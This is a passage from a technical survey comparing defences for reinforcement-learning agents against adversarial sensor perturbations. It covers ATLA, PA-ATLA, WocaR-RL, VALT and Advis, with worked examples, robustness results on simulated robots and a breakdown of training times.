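The cycle then repeats. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent and the adversary one PPO update each per cycle and didn't try other ratios. Their published pseudocode updates the agent before the adversary, but this matters only in the first cycle, when the agent meets an untrained adversary. Each cycle needs two batches of data where plain PPO needs one, and Andam and colleagues estimate that training the second agent roughly doubles the computation.

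Both PPO learners have a policy network and a value network. The agent's value network is used only during training, so it could in principle take the true states from the simulator. Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they trained the agent's policy and advantage estimates on true states, so both use the false observations.

Taking turns doesn't guarantee that the two sides settle down. The three-state example from the 2020 paper shows how they can go round in circles. In state 1 only action B pays, and in states 2 and 3 only action A does. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always chooses correctly has a return of 100. Suppose now that each side learns the perfect reply to the other:

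- The adversary reports state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. The agent always picks the wrong action, and its return is 0.
- The agent learns to do the opposite of before, with action B when it sees state 2 and action A when it sees state 1. Its return is 100 again.
- The adversary switches to reporting states 1 and 2 truthfully and reports state 3 as state 2. The return is back to 0.
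- The agent goes back to its original policy, and the cycle repeats.

There may be no single best policy for the training to settle on. In this example, Zhang and colleagues calculated that tossing a coin gives a return of 50 in every state, while always picking action A gives a worst-case return of 100 in states 2 and 3 but 0 in state 1.

ATLA partly avoids such wild swings because PPO's clipping limits each side to a small change per update. An agent that keeps some randomness in its actions is also harder to exploit completely. Zhang and colleagues sometimes needed a larger *entropy bonus*, a term in the training loss that rewards the agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out. They explain that the agent needs to explore more because learning under attack is harder. They report that training converged reliably on all four of their robots, although it took more steps than training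 without an adversary.

### Why memory helps

Zhang and colleagues proved that an agent training against a frozen adversary faces a partially observable MDP, in which a hidden state produces each observation with some probability. The adversary sets those probabilities. In the three-state example, the first adversary reports both state 2 and state 3 as state 1. In the grid world, when the adversary reports one cell, the agent may be in any of several cells around it.

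The best policy in such a problem generally depends on the history of observations and actions. If an agent in the grid world knew its position a moment ago and then moved up, it can rule out most of the cells that the latest report might stand for. Zhang and colleagues solved the grid world against the fixed adversary with SARSOP, a program for small partially observable problems. The resulting policy had eight internal memory states and earned close to the full reward. But SARSOP computed it for one adversary, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

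Programs like SARSOP can't handle a walking robot, so Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in them. PPO works as before, except that the probability of each action depends on the history instead of the latest observation alone. To train the memory, the algorithm traces the effect of earlier observations back through up to 100 steps. If a robot's readings include both positions and speeds, such an agent could in principle detect when a reported position doesn't match the speed reported a moment earlier. Zhang and colleagues didn't examine what their networks remembered.

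Their results on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, show how much each ingredient contributed:

| Training method | Return under the strongest attack on Ant |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | −513 |
| ATLA without memory | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 716 |
| SA-PPO, without memory or adversary | 2511 |
| ATLA with LSTM and SA-Reg | 3765 |

Memory helped little when an agent had never trained under attack. Adding memory to ATLA improved its results, but adding SA-Reg improved them most. Zhang and colleagues had expected the two defences to complement each other, since the adversary targets weaknesses in the policy and the SA-Reg penalty makes the network less sensitive. On Ant, sensitivity seems to have been the larger problem, which also weakens the idea that walking robots fail mainly because of fragile policies, at least for robots with many sensors.

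The combined method calculates its penalty with two steps of SGLD, because convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for an LSTM. Its code probably inherited the bug in SGLD's noise term, so the penalty in these agents may have been weaker than intended.

The label "ATLA" can therefore be misleading in later work. When Sun and colleagues compare their defence with "ATLA-PPO", they mean the version with an LSTM and SA-Reg. A good score for that agent is evidence for combining regularisation with adversarial training, but doesn't show how well adversarial training works by itself.

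### PA-ATLA: choosing the action instead of the observation

ATLA's adversary must output one number for every number in the observation, which means 111 numbers at each step for Ant, and its only feedback is the reward. Andam and colleagues describe this as one of ATLA's two main limitations, the other being the computation needed to train a second agent. The problem is much worse with images. An Atari agent receives a stack of four screen images with thousands of pixels, so the adversary must output thousands of numbers, while the agent chooses from at most 18 actions.

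A false observation can do harm only by changing what the agent does, so two false observations that lead to the same action probabilities are equally useful to an adversary. Sun and colleagues use this fact to split the task in their attack, PA-AD. A network called the *director* learns by reinforcement learning which behaviour to provoke. A separate, non-learning procedure called the *actor* uses the gradients of the agent's network to find an observation that produces that behaviour.

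They also proved that the director only has to choose a direction, because there is always a strongest adversary that pushes as far as the budget allows. Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the budget allows an adversary to shift this to 0.6 and 0.4 at most. If the probabilities change gradually in this one state while everything else stays the same, the agent's return either rises all the way, falls all the way or stays constant, so the adversary never gains by stopping partway.

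The director's output depends on the agent. If the agent draws its actions at random from a short list, the director outputs a number for each action, indicating whether to raise or lower its probability. These numbers sum to zero. If the agent always picks the action that looks best, the director outputs the action it wants the agent to take. For a walking robot, the director outputs a target â for the motor commands, and the actor looks for the observation in B(s) that brings the agent's command as close as possible to â.

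An attack on a walking robot then takes four steps:

1. The director sees the true state s and picks a target â.
2. The actor calculates how the squared distance between the agent's command and â depends on each sensor reading, and moves every reading by ε in the direction that reduces the distance. This is a targeted version of FGSM.
3. The agent acts on the false observation.
4. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and PPO later uses it to update the director's network.

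Suppose a robot has one motor and two sensor readings. In the true state, the agent's command is 0.50. It rises by 2 for each unit the first reading rises and falls by 1 for each unit the second reading rises. The actor can change each reading by at most ε = 0.05, and its target is a command of 0.20. It lowers the first reading by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, so the command drops by 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.15, to 0.35. This is above the target, but it is the lowest command possible within the limit.

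A target of 0.45 would have the same effect, because FGSM always moves the readings by the full ε and overshoots. With one motor, the director in effect chooses only between "up" and "down". It has more choices with several motors, but far fewer than an adversary that sets every reading separately. Ant has eight motors, so the director outputs 8 numbers instead of 111.

The actor also makes the attack damaging before the director has learned much. An untrained director picks poor targets, but the actor still pushes the agent's behaviour as far as it can towards them. An untrained ATLA adversary produces little more than random noise, which agents usually tolerate well. In Pong, after the same number of training steps, the adversary that set pixels directly had lowered an undefended agent's score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD had lowered it to −21. The advantage is less certain when there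 are few readings. On HalfCheetah, which has 17, the direct adversary's final attack was stronger.

PA-AD needs access to the agent's weights, which an outside attacker may not have. This doesn't matter during training, because whoever trains the agent has the weights. PA-ATLA therefore uses ATLA's alternating cycle, with the director and actor in place of the direct adversary, and the agent still learns from the data it collects under attack.

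The proof that PA-AD can find the strongest adversary assumes that the actor solves its search exactly and that the director learns the best possible policy, but neither holds in practice. FGSM treats the network as linear across the whole box and moves nearly every reading to the edge of its permitted range, so PA-AD can miss a damaging observation inside the box. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters less than the difficulty of learning to control thousands of pixels by trial and error. They suggest strengthening the attack by replacing FGSM with a multi-step search, which would require more gradient calculations at every environment step.

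## Can an agent prepare for the worst case without a separately trained adversary?

A learned adversary plans ahead, but ATLA and PA-ATLA need separate environment steps to train it. Three later methods, WocaR-RL, VALT and Advis, estimate long-term damage from data the agent collects for its own training.

### Two routes home

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to walk home past some rocks and a bomb. It compares two policies that get home safely when nobody interferes, one passing close to the bomb and the other staying well away from it.

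Suppose both policies are equally smooth, so a false observation can turn the agent by only a few degrees. That turn is harmless far from the bomb but can be fatal next to it, yet SA-Reg gives both policies the same penalty. Training can favour the safer route only if it estimates the value of each choice under attack.

ATLA gets this information by letting an adversary push the agent into the bomb. WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), Liang and colleagues' method, calculates it from runs without attacks.

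### A value function for the worst case

The calculation starts from the actions that an adversary could provoke in a given state:

A_adv(s, π) = { a : π(x) = a for some observation x in B(s) }

Trained agents usually act without randomness, so π(x) here is the single action the agent takes when it sees x. In the SA-Reg example, no false observation could push the one-motor robot's command below 0.38 or above 0.59, so the set lies between those two numbers.

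Let Q_wc(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and the strongest adversary attacks at every later step. It satisfies

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′, π) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. An ordinary value function would use the action that the policy prefers in s′. This one uses the worst action that an adversary could provoke there.

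Suppose the agent in the example chooses one of the two routes with its first step and then makes one more decision. The first step gives no reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On both routes, an adversary can make the agent either go straight or swerve slightly.

| Route | Value of going straight | Value of swerving | Ordinary value of choosing the route | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
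| Past the bomb | 10 | −20 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × (−20) = −18 |
| Away from the bomb | 9 | 8 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

An agent trained in the ordinary way takes the route past the bomb, while one that follows the worst-case values takes the other route. In a longer task, repeating the calculation passes low values back from state to state, so a choice made many steps before the bomb also gets a low value. Liang and colleagues proved that the repeated calculation converges to the correct worst-case values for any fixed policy, with each pass multiplying the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor γ.

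This needs no data collected under attack, because an attack on observations doesn't change the environment. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the true state s and the action a, even if a false observation caused that action. A step recorded without an attack therefore provides R(s, a) and s′, and the minimum over A_adv represents the attack's effect.

This approach has a weakness that ATLA doesn't share. An unattacked agent may seldom swerve towards the bomb, so the value network may have to estimate the outcome from little data. ATLA's adversary pushes the agent into such states, and the agent learns from the actual result.

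### From the formula to a training method

WocaR-RL trains an extra network, the worst-attack critic, to predict Q_wc. For each recorded step, the target is the reward plus γ times the lowest value the critic gives to any action in A_adv for the next state. In Atari games, the code can compare the few available actions one by one. For walking robots, it searches the range of motor commands with 50 steps of gradient descent.

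Convex relaxation gives the range of actions, which may include some that no attack could provoke. Including extra actions cannot raise the minimum, so an exact solution would give a lower bound on the worst-case value. Liang and colleagues consider this an advantage over ATLA, where a poorly trained adversary makes the agent look safer than it is.

The bound is not guaranteed in practice, because the critic is an approximation and gradient descent may miss the lowest value. Andam and colleagues found a bigger problem in the original code when they reimplemented the method. The code calculates the range of actions with a fixed budget of 0.01 for every robot. The usual test budgets are 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, so training covers attacks only a fifth to a fifteenth as large as those in the tests.

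Liang and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the rewards that agents earned under PA-AD during training on Walker2d and Ant. The two followed the same trend, which supports using the critic to tell which policies are more robust. However, this check can't confirm a lower bound, because the training code normalises rewards and the two are therefore on different scales.

The critic affects the policy through an extra term in the loss, which favours actions with high worst-case values. In the PPO version that Andam and colleagues describe, the clipped loss uses

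A(s, a) + κ₁ · Q_wc(s, a)

in place of the advantage A(s, a). Suppose that κ₁ is 0.5 and that stepping towards the bomb has an advantage of 0.3 and a worst-case value of −1.0 on the normalised scale. The sum is −0.2, so PPO makes the step less likely although it pays off without an attack. A step towards the safer route with an advantage of −0.3 and a worst-case value of 0.8 gets 0.1, and PPO makes it more likely. A larger κ₁ gives more weight to the worst case.

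This term teaches the agent to choose safer routes, but an oversensitive network can still lose reward on a safe route. WocaR-RL therefore keeps the SA-Reg penalty and multiplies it in each state by an importance weight:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

The weight is large where a wrong action would greatly reduce future reward. With the values in the table, it is 10 − (−20) = 30 beside the bomb and 9 − 8 = 1 on the other route. A KL divergence of 0.08 would therefore add 2.4 to the penalty beside the bomb and 0.08 on the other route. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found that the weight was high when the ball was close to the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action hardly affected future rewards.

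Ablation experiments removed parts of WocaR-RL in turn to test which ones mattered. On Hopper, WocaR-RL still did better than ATLA and PA-ATLA when all three trained without the SA-Reg penalty, which suggests that the critic helps independently of the penalty. On HalfCheetah, the importance weights improved the results, especially under learned attacks, and they also helped when added to plain SA-PPO. But according to Andam and colleagues, the published code doesn't implement these weights, so it can't be used as it stands to repeat that comparison.

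The trained agents also moved differently on Walker2d, where the WocaR-RL agent lowered its body and the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping agent had adapted too closely to one attacker. Lowering the body would be a safer way to walk, much like taking the safer route home, but a few recorded gaits are only suggestive evidence.

### VALT: an adversary derived from the agent's critic

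Unlike PPO, *off-policy* methods keep past steps in a replay buffer and reuse them many times, so they often need far fewer environment steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a common choice for continuous control. It learns the action values Q(s, a) along with the policy, and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.

ATLA is hard to combine with off-policy methods such as SAC. Its adversary must learn from runs with the current agent while the agent's weights are frozen, but SAC updates the agent after every environment step, and its replay buffer is full of data from older versions of the agent. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a method called virtual alternative training (VALT).

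VALT relies on the fact that the adversary's gain is the agent's loss. Nakanishi and colleagues proved that, for a fixed agent, the adversary's values are the agent's values with the sign reversed. If the agent's critic already predicts the return under attack, the harm from a false observation x in state s can be calculated by finding the action the agent would take on seeing x and looking up that action's value in s. The adversary therefore needs neither a value function nor environment steps of its own.

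The early value-function attacks were short-sighted, but VALT trains its critic on targets that include attacks on all later steps. In the delivery-robot example, the critic would value Main Street at 2 and Side Street at 6, so an adversary that minimises these values would let the robot enter Main Street.

The adversary in VALT is *soft*, meaning that it doesn't always pick the worst observation. In one version, the probability of showing x is proportional to

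exp( −V(s, x) / α )

for every x in B(s), where V(s, x) is the agent's expected return if it sees x, including SAC's bonus for randomness. If only two observations were possible, with values of 2 and 6, the adversary would show the worse one with a probability of 73% at α = 4 and 98% at α = 1.

Nakanishi and colleagues built two versions. VALT-SOFT trains an adversary network to imitate this distribution, using stored states and the agent's critic. VALT-EPS has no adversary network. With a set probability, it uses two steps of gradient search to find a damaging observation, and otherwise it draws a random one from B(s).

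Training goes through these steps:

1. The agent takes a step in the environment, sometimes with an altered observation, and the code stores the true state, the action, the reward and the next true state.
2. SAC draws a batch of 256 stored steps.
3. For each next state s′, the adversary supplies a false observation. The agent picks an action a′ from it, and the critic learns to predict r + γ·Q(s′, a′), apart from the bonus for randomness.
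4. For each state s, the adversary supplies another false observation. The policy changes so that its response to this observation has a higher value in the true state.
5. VALT-SOFT also updates the adversary network so that its observations trigger actions of lower value.

On three of the four robots in the main experiment, step 4 also includes the SA-Reg penalty.

VALT still collects some of its data under attack, so it is a form of adversarial training with a single stream of data. The right share of attacked steps depends on the task. An even mix of ordinary and altered observations generally worked well. HalfCheetah agents trained entirely on altered observations, but on Ant this made VALT-SOFT too pessimistic and training broke down. (VALT-EPS alters these observations at random, because running a gradient search at every environment step takes too long.)

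Nakanishi and colleagues compared VALT with three other versions of SAC: the plain algorithm, SAC with SA-Reg, and SAC with an adversary that PPO trains separately in the environment, as in ATLA. They tested the agent from the median training run against a range of attacks, including SA-RL (ATLA's learned attack) and PA-AD, with 20 episodes each. This table gives the lowest average return under any attack:

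| Robot | Plain SAC | SAC with SA-Reg | SAC with separate adversary | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2026 | 1823 | 4647 | 3584 |
| Hopper | 2979 | 2947 | 3198 | 3212 | 2986 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5180 | 1343 | 3442 | 4981 |
| Ant | −1953 | 68 | −354 | 1487 | 2757 |

VALT used 1 million environment steps on HalfCheetah, 0.5 million on Hopper, 1.5 million on Walker2d and 3 million on Ant, the same as plain SAC. The separate adversary added 5 million steps on the first three robots and 10 million on Ant, yet the agents trained against it did worse than both versions of VALT on every robot except Hopper. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that two separate learners are hard to keep in balance, and that a soft adversary makes training more stable.

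VALT's advantage was clearest on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, plain SAC already resisted the attacks, so there was little for a defence to improve. On Walker2d, SA-Reg alone did best. Scores also varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1297 for VALT-SOFT on Ant.

On HalfCheetah without an attack, the agents trained for robustness scored well below plain SAC. Plain SAC scored 10,985, the two VALT agents about 6,000, and SAC with SA-Reg 6,350, so the drop wasn't specific to VALT.

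VALT is harder to compare with PPO because one of the attacks used on VALT relies on the agent's own Q-values, which PPO doesn't learn. On Ant, PPO with SA-Reg and an LSTM had a worst score of 3196 after 10 million steps, above VALT-SOFT's 2757 after 3 million. VALT-SOFT's lowest score came from the Q-value attack, since a critic that has learned to predict damage also helps an attacker who has access to it. Without this attack, VALT-SOFT's lowest score would have been 3088.

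Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining WocaR-RL with SAC, but it didn't work consistently on the four robots. Any off-policy defence is difficult partly because the buffer holds states visited by older agents under older attacks. They list this mismatch as an open problem for VALT too.

### Advis: reweighting ordinary runs

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues proposed Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which reuses the runs that PPO has already collected to estimate what the average return would have been under attack. It needs neither an extra critic nor an adversary.

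*Importance sampling* uses data from one policy to evaluate another. Suppose an agent goes left half the time and earns 10, and goes right half the time and earns 2. To estimate what it would earn if it went left only 20% of the time, we weight each run to the left by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each run to the right by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted average is (0.4 × 10 + 1.6 × 2)/2 = 3.6, which is what the second policy would earn on average, and we can calculate it without running that policy.

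For a run of several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step:

ρ = [ π̂(a₀|s₀) / π_old(a₀|s₀) ] × [ π̂(a₁|s₁) / π_old(a₁|s₁) ] × …

Here π_old is the policy that collected the data, and π̂ is RADIAL's worst-case probability, which is low for good actions and high for bad ones. The environment's probabilities contribute the same factor to both policies' chances of producing the run, so they cancel out and Advis doesn't require them. The estimated return under attack is each run's return multiplied by its ρ, averaged over the batch.

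In the RADIAL example, the ratio was 0.71 for a good action and 1.17 for a bad one. Suppose PPO has collected two runs of three steps, one with only good actions and one with only bad actions:

| Run | Weight after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good actions | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 10 |
| Three bad actions | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.60 | 2 |

The ordinary average return is 6. The estimate under attack is (0.36 × 10 + 1.60 × 2)/2 = 3.4. Because the ratios multiply, a series of small changes has a large combined effect. A penalty applied to each state separately would not account for this effect.

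Advis adds one of three terms to PPO's loss. The simplest is the negative of the estimated return under attack, −3.4 in the example, so training raises that estimate. Another is the squared difference between the ordinary and estimated returns, (6 − 3.4)² = 6.76. The last is the difference itself, 2.6, or zero if the estimate is higher than the ordinary return, which can happen early in training. Andam and colleagues found that the best term varied between robots.

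### When the weights vanish or explode

Multiplying ratios becomes a problem in long runs because the weights can become extremely small or large. After 100 good actions with a ratio of 0.71, the weight is about 10⁻¹⁵, and the run has almost no effect on the estimate. After 100 bad actions with a ratio of 1.17, the weight is 6.6 million, and a single run can determine the whole estimate. Episodes in the walking tasks can last 1,000 steps, over which even ratios of 0.99 and 1.01 would give weights of 0.00004 and 21,000.

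Andam and colleagues take several measures against this:

- As in SA-Reg, they raise the attack budget gradually, and they reach the full budget after 75% of training. Early on, the worst-case policy is close to the ordinary one and the ratios are close to 1. Later, the agent should have become less sensitive, which also keeps the ratios moderate.
- They can weight each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect an earlier reward. In the run of good actions, the first reward would then have a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.36.
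- They can divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. In the example, this gives (0.36 × 10 + 1.60 × 2)/(0.36 + 1.60) = 3.5. A huge weight can then no longer push the estimate above the highest return in the batch. This introduces a bias, but the bias shrinks as the amount of data grows.
- They calculate the weights over short windows of consecutive steps instead of whole episodes, and cap extreme values.

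In the tests, the estimators that divide by the sum of the weights generally produced more robust agents than the one that only weights rewards step by step. The estimator that does both had the lowest variance.

The windows limit Advis's time horizon. If the weights restart at 1 in each window, Advis doesn't fully count damage that builds up over a longer period. The code can carry the weights over from one window to the next, but the gradient still covers only the current window.

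Andam and colleagues call their estimators unbiased or consistent, but this holds only if the worst-case probabilities π̂ form a proper policy. RADIAL picks the worst observation separately for each action. For the one-motor robot, the worst mean is 0.38 if the good action was 0.70, but 0.59 if it was 0.30. No single false observation produces both means, so the probabilities need not sum to 1, and the estimate can be higher or lower than the true worst-case return.

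RADIAL also uses ordinary advantages, which assume no later attacks, to identify bad actions. For the delivery robot, entering Side Street looks bad because it earns 8 instead of 10. Advis would therefore give more weight to runs through Side Street, although the strongest adversary would leave the robot on Main Street. Advis adds up the effects of many attacks but doesn't plan them as ATLA, WocaR-RL and VALT do. A rough estimate may still be enough to train a robust agent, and in Andam and colleagues' own tests Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three main robots.

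### What each method adds to training

Andam and colleagues classify defences by whether they need extra environment steps, whether they need extra networks and whether they account for long-term effects. They also list ACoE (adversarial counterfactual error), which Belaire and colleagues proposed in 2025. ACoE trains two extra networks to estimate the difference between the returns with and without an attack, and reduces that difference. Andam and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it hadn't converged after 2 million steps.

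The table below adds the two versions of VALT and separates Advis from the methods that plan ahead. "Extra" means beyond what the underlying algorithm, PPO or SAC, already uses.

| Method | Extra environment steps | Extra networks | Effects over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | None | None | Not counted |
| RADIAL | None | None | Not counted |
| ATLA | Yes, to train the adversary | Adversary's policy and value networks | Counted |
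| PA-ATLA | Yes, to train the director | Director's policy and value networks | Counted |
| WocaR-RL | None | Worst-attack critic | Counted |
| ACoE | None | Two | Counted |
| VALT-EPS | None | None | Counted |
| VALT-SOFT | None | Adversary's policy network | Counted |
| Advis | None | None | Added up, mainly within a window, without planning |

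## Where does the training time go?

A defence that needs no extra environment steps can still be slow to train. On HalfCheetah, ATLA uses twice as many environment steps as SA-Reg, but took only 16% longer when Andam and colleagues timed both. ATLA spends more time collecting data, but SA-Reg has to calculate bounds at every network update. Some methods also calculate attacks during data collection. Tuning adds further training time, because every method has settings that are usually chosen by training many agents and keeping the best.

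### Hours on HalfCheetah

Andam and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for 2 million steps on Intel Xeon processors, using small networks with two layers of 64 neurons. The adversaries in ATLA and PA-ATLA trained for another 2 million steps. The team ran each defence on its own, so ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL trained without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier work had added to them. The table gives average training times in hours. "Optimisation" covers all network updates, including calculating bounds.

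| Method | Total | Data collection | Optimisation | Bounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 | – |
| SA-Reg | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 | 0.01 |
| ATLA | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 | – |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 | – |
| Advis, batch size close to the others | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| Advis, larger batches | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.15 |

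SA-Reg spends 0.88 hours more on optimisation than plain PPO. Calculating the bounds takes 0.60 hours, and turning them into a penalty takes 0.05. The remaining 0.23 hours probably go into the gradient step, which also has to compute how each weight affects the bounds. RADIAL adds similar amounts of time because it also needs new bounds at every update.

The bounds take so long because they have to be recalculated whenever the network's weights change. For example, if PPO goes through its data ten times in batches of 64, 2 million steps lead to 312,500 updates, and SA-Reg calculates new bounds for each one. The total of 0.60 hours works out to about 7 milliseconds per update.

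WocaR-RL needs bounds mainly to train its worst-attack critic. In the pseudocode, it calculates them for the critic once per batch of new data, which would explain why the calculation takes only 0.01 hours. Its optimisation is still the slowest in the table. Most of the 1.18 hours that WocaR-RL adds to PPO's optimisation probably go into training the critic, which involves 50-step searches for the worst action.

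ATLA trains two PPO learners and calculates no bounds. Optimisation takes 1.73 hours, slightly less than twice plain PPO's 0.92 and close to SA-Reg's 1.80. With networks this small, updating a second learner takes about as long as calculating bounds for the first. The difference in total time therefore comes from data collection, which takes 0.77 hours for ATLA and 0.38 for SA-Reg. Both need about 0.7 milliseconds per environment step, so running the adversary's network adds almost no time to a step.

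PA-ATLA uses as many steps as ATLA and spends the same time on optimisation, but its data collection takes 2.83 hours. It calculates a gradient for the attack at every step, which raises the time per step from 0.7 to 2.5 milliseconds and adds 2.06 hours, which is 45% of its total training time. These calculations are slow partly because each handles only as many observations as there are parallel environments (two in these runs), whereas an update handles 64 at once. If each gradient took the same time, a stronger attack with ten gradient steps instead of one would raise PA-ATLA's training time to about 23 hours.

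Advis took 0.87 hours to train, less than plain PPO, although it does everything PPO does and also calculates bounds. Andam and colleagues point out that it was faster because it ran in five parallel environments and used larger batches, which meant fewer updates. When they timed Advis with a batch size close to that of the other methods, it took 1.67 hours, 24% less than SA-Reg.

Even this comparison may make Advis look faster than it is. Advis calculates the same worst-case probabilities as RADIAL at every update, but computing the bounds took 0.36 hours for Advis and 0.67 hours for RADIAL, so Advis probably still made fewer updates. With identical settings, the two methods should take about equally long.

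Plain PPO's training time is also slightly doubtful. It collected its data in 0.25 hours, while SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL took 0.38 hours for the same number of unattacked steps. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If PPO had also taken 0.38 hours, its total would be 1.31 hours, and SA-Reg would take 1.7 times as long as PPO instead of 1.9 times.

### When environment steps are slow

HalfCheetah is a simple simulation that runs quickly. Suppose that data collection took k times as long, apart from PA-ATLA's attack calculations, and that nothing else changed. The training times in hours would be

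SA-Reg: 0.38·k + 1.80

ATLA: 0.77·k + 1.73

PA-ATLA: 0.77·k + 2.06 + 1.73

| Time per environment step | SA-Reg | ATLA | PA-ATLA | ATLA relative to SA-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 0.96 |
| As measured | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 1.16 |
| 10 times as long | 5.6 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 times as long | 39.8 | 78.7 | 80.8 | 2.0 |

As the simulator gets slower, data collection dominates training time, and the ratio of ATLA's training time to SA-Reg's approaches 0.77/0.38, or about 2. With a very fast simulator, the two would take about the same time. PA-ATLA takes about twice as long as SA-Reg at any simulator speed. The extra time comes from its attack calculations when simulator steps are fast, and from the additional steps it needs when they are slow.

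On a physical robot that makes 20 decisions per second, 2 million steps take 28 hours and 4 million take 56, so SA-Reg's 1.8 hours of optimisation hardly matter. Running many simulators in parallel can shorten training time without reducing total computation, but a laboratory with a single robot doesn't have this option.

The factor of 2 also depends on the agent needing the same number of steps with either defence. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on Hopper, the ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps and the SA-PPO agents for 2 million. If the adversary gets as many steps as the agent, ATLA needs 10 million steps in total, five times as many as SA-PPO. If each step took ten times as long as on HalfCheetah, these runs would take about 24 hours for ATLA and 5.6 hours for SA-Reg.

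### Larger networks and images

The hours on HalfCheetah come from very small networks. The policy network has 17 inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and 6 outputs, so one pass through it takes

17 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 6 = 5,568 multiplications.

Interval bound propagation needs about twice as many multiplications as an ordinary forward pass through the policy network, because it passes both the midpoint and the width of each range through the network. ATLA's adversary has 17 outputs, compared with the policy's 6, and a forward pass through it takes 6,272 multiplications.

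With 256 neurons per layer, the policy network would need 71,424 multiplications, about 13 times as many. The multiplications for the interval bounds would grow by the same factor, and those for an equally wide adversary by nearly as much, so SA-Reg and ATLA should still have similar optimisation times. Data collection would take up a smaller share of the total, which would bring the two methods' total training times closer together. Training time would probably grow more slowly than the number of multiplications at first, because much of the time with tiny networks is likely to be fixed software overhead.

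Tighter bounds can take far more computation than an ordinary pass, especially when the input is large. For the second layer of the HalfCheetah network, CROWN needs at least 64 × 64 × 17, or about 70,000, multiplications to track the dependence on the inputs, 13 times as many as an ordinary pass. If the same network received four images of 84 × 84 pixels, this calculation would take 116 million multiplications, 64 times as many as an ordinary pass. Networks for images normally have a different structure, so these figures only illustrate the trend. A hybrid called CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work by using simple intervals for the hidden layers and tracking the dependence on the inputs only for the outputs.

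SA-Reg's search methods don't calculate bounds. Single-round power iteration needs about one extra gradient calculation per update, and SGLD needs one for each of its steps. The 2.19 hours were measured with convex relaxation, so SA-Reg might train faster with power iteration, especially if the network is large.

The only training times available for image inputs come from Liang and colleagues, who trained DQN agents on Atari games for 6 million frames each on the same hardware. Training took about 35 hours with SA-Reg's DQN penalty, 17 with RADIAL and 18 with WocaR-RL. SA-Reg's extra 18 hours over RADIAL must therefore come from its penalty or from other differences in the code. The SA-Reg agents may have used a tighter kind of bound than RADIAL's interval bounds, which could explain the gap, but Liang and colleagues don't break the hours down. WocaR-RL's critic adds little time in these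 games, where it doesn't need the 50-step search.

In these figures, the choice of penalty can double the training time on images. No time is given for plain DQN, so we can't tell how much a penalty adds to ordinary training. The figures also omit ATLA and PA-ATLA, which had no DQN versions. Liang and colleagues explain that alternating training can require a lot of computation with DQN.

### Older comparisons of hours and steps

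In 2022, Liang and colleagues presented efficiency as WocaR-RL's main advantage. They reported that it converged in 50% less time than the best earlier method (PA-ATLA, in the case of Walker2d) on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and in 32% less on Ant. The later measurements on HalfCheetah are similar, with WocaR-RL taking 2.49 hours, 46% less than PA-ATLA's 4.57. But it was only 2% faster than ATLA. The 2.08 hours it saved over PA-ATLA nearly equal the 2.06 hours that PA-ATLA spends on attack calculations. On a fast simulator, then, WocaR-RL saves time mainly by avoiding these calculations, and less by using fewer environment steps.

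For the number of steps, Nakanishi and colleagues give the most complete list. Their counts, in millions of environment steps, include those used to train an adversary:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with or without SA-Reg | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| ATLA and PA-ATLA | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| WocaR-RL | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| SAC, with or without SA-Reg | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
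| VALT | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| SAC with a separate adversary | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

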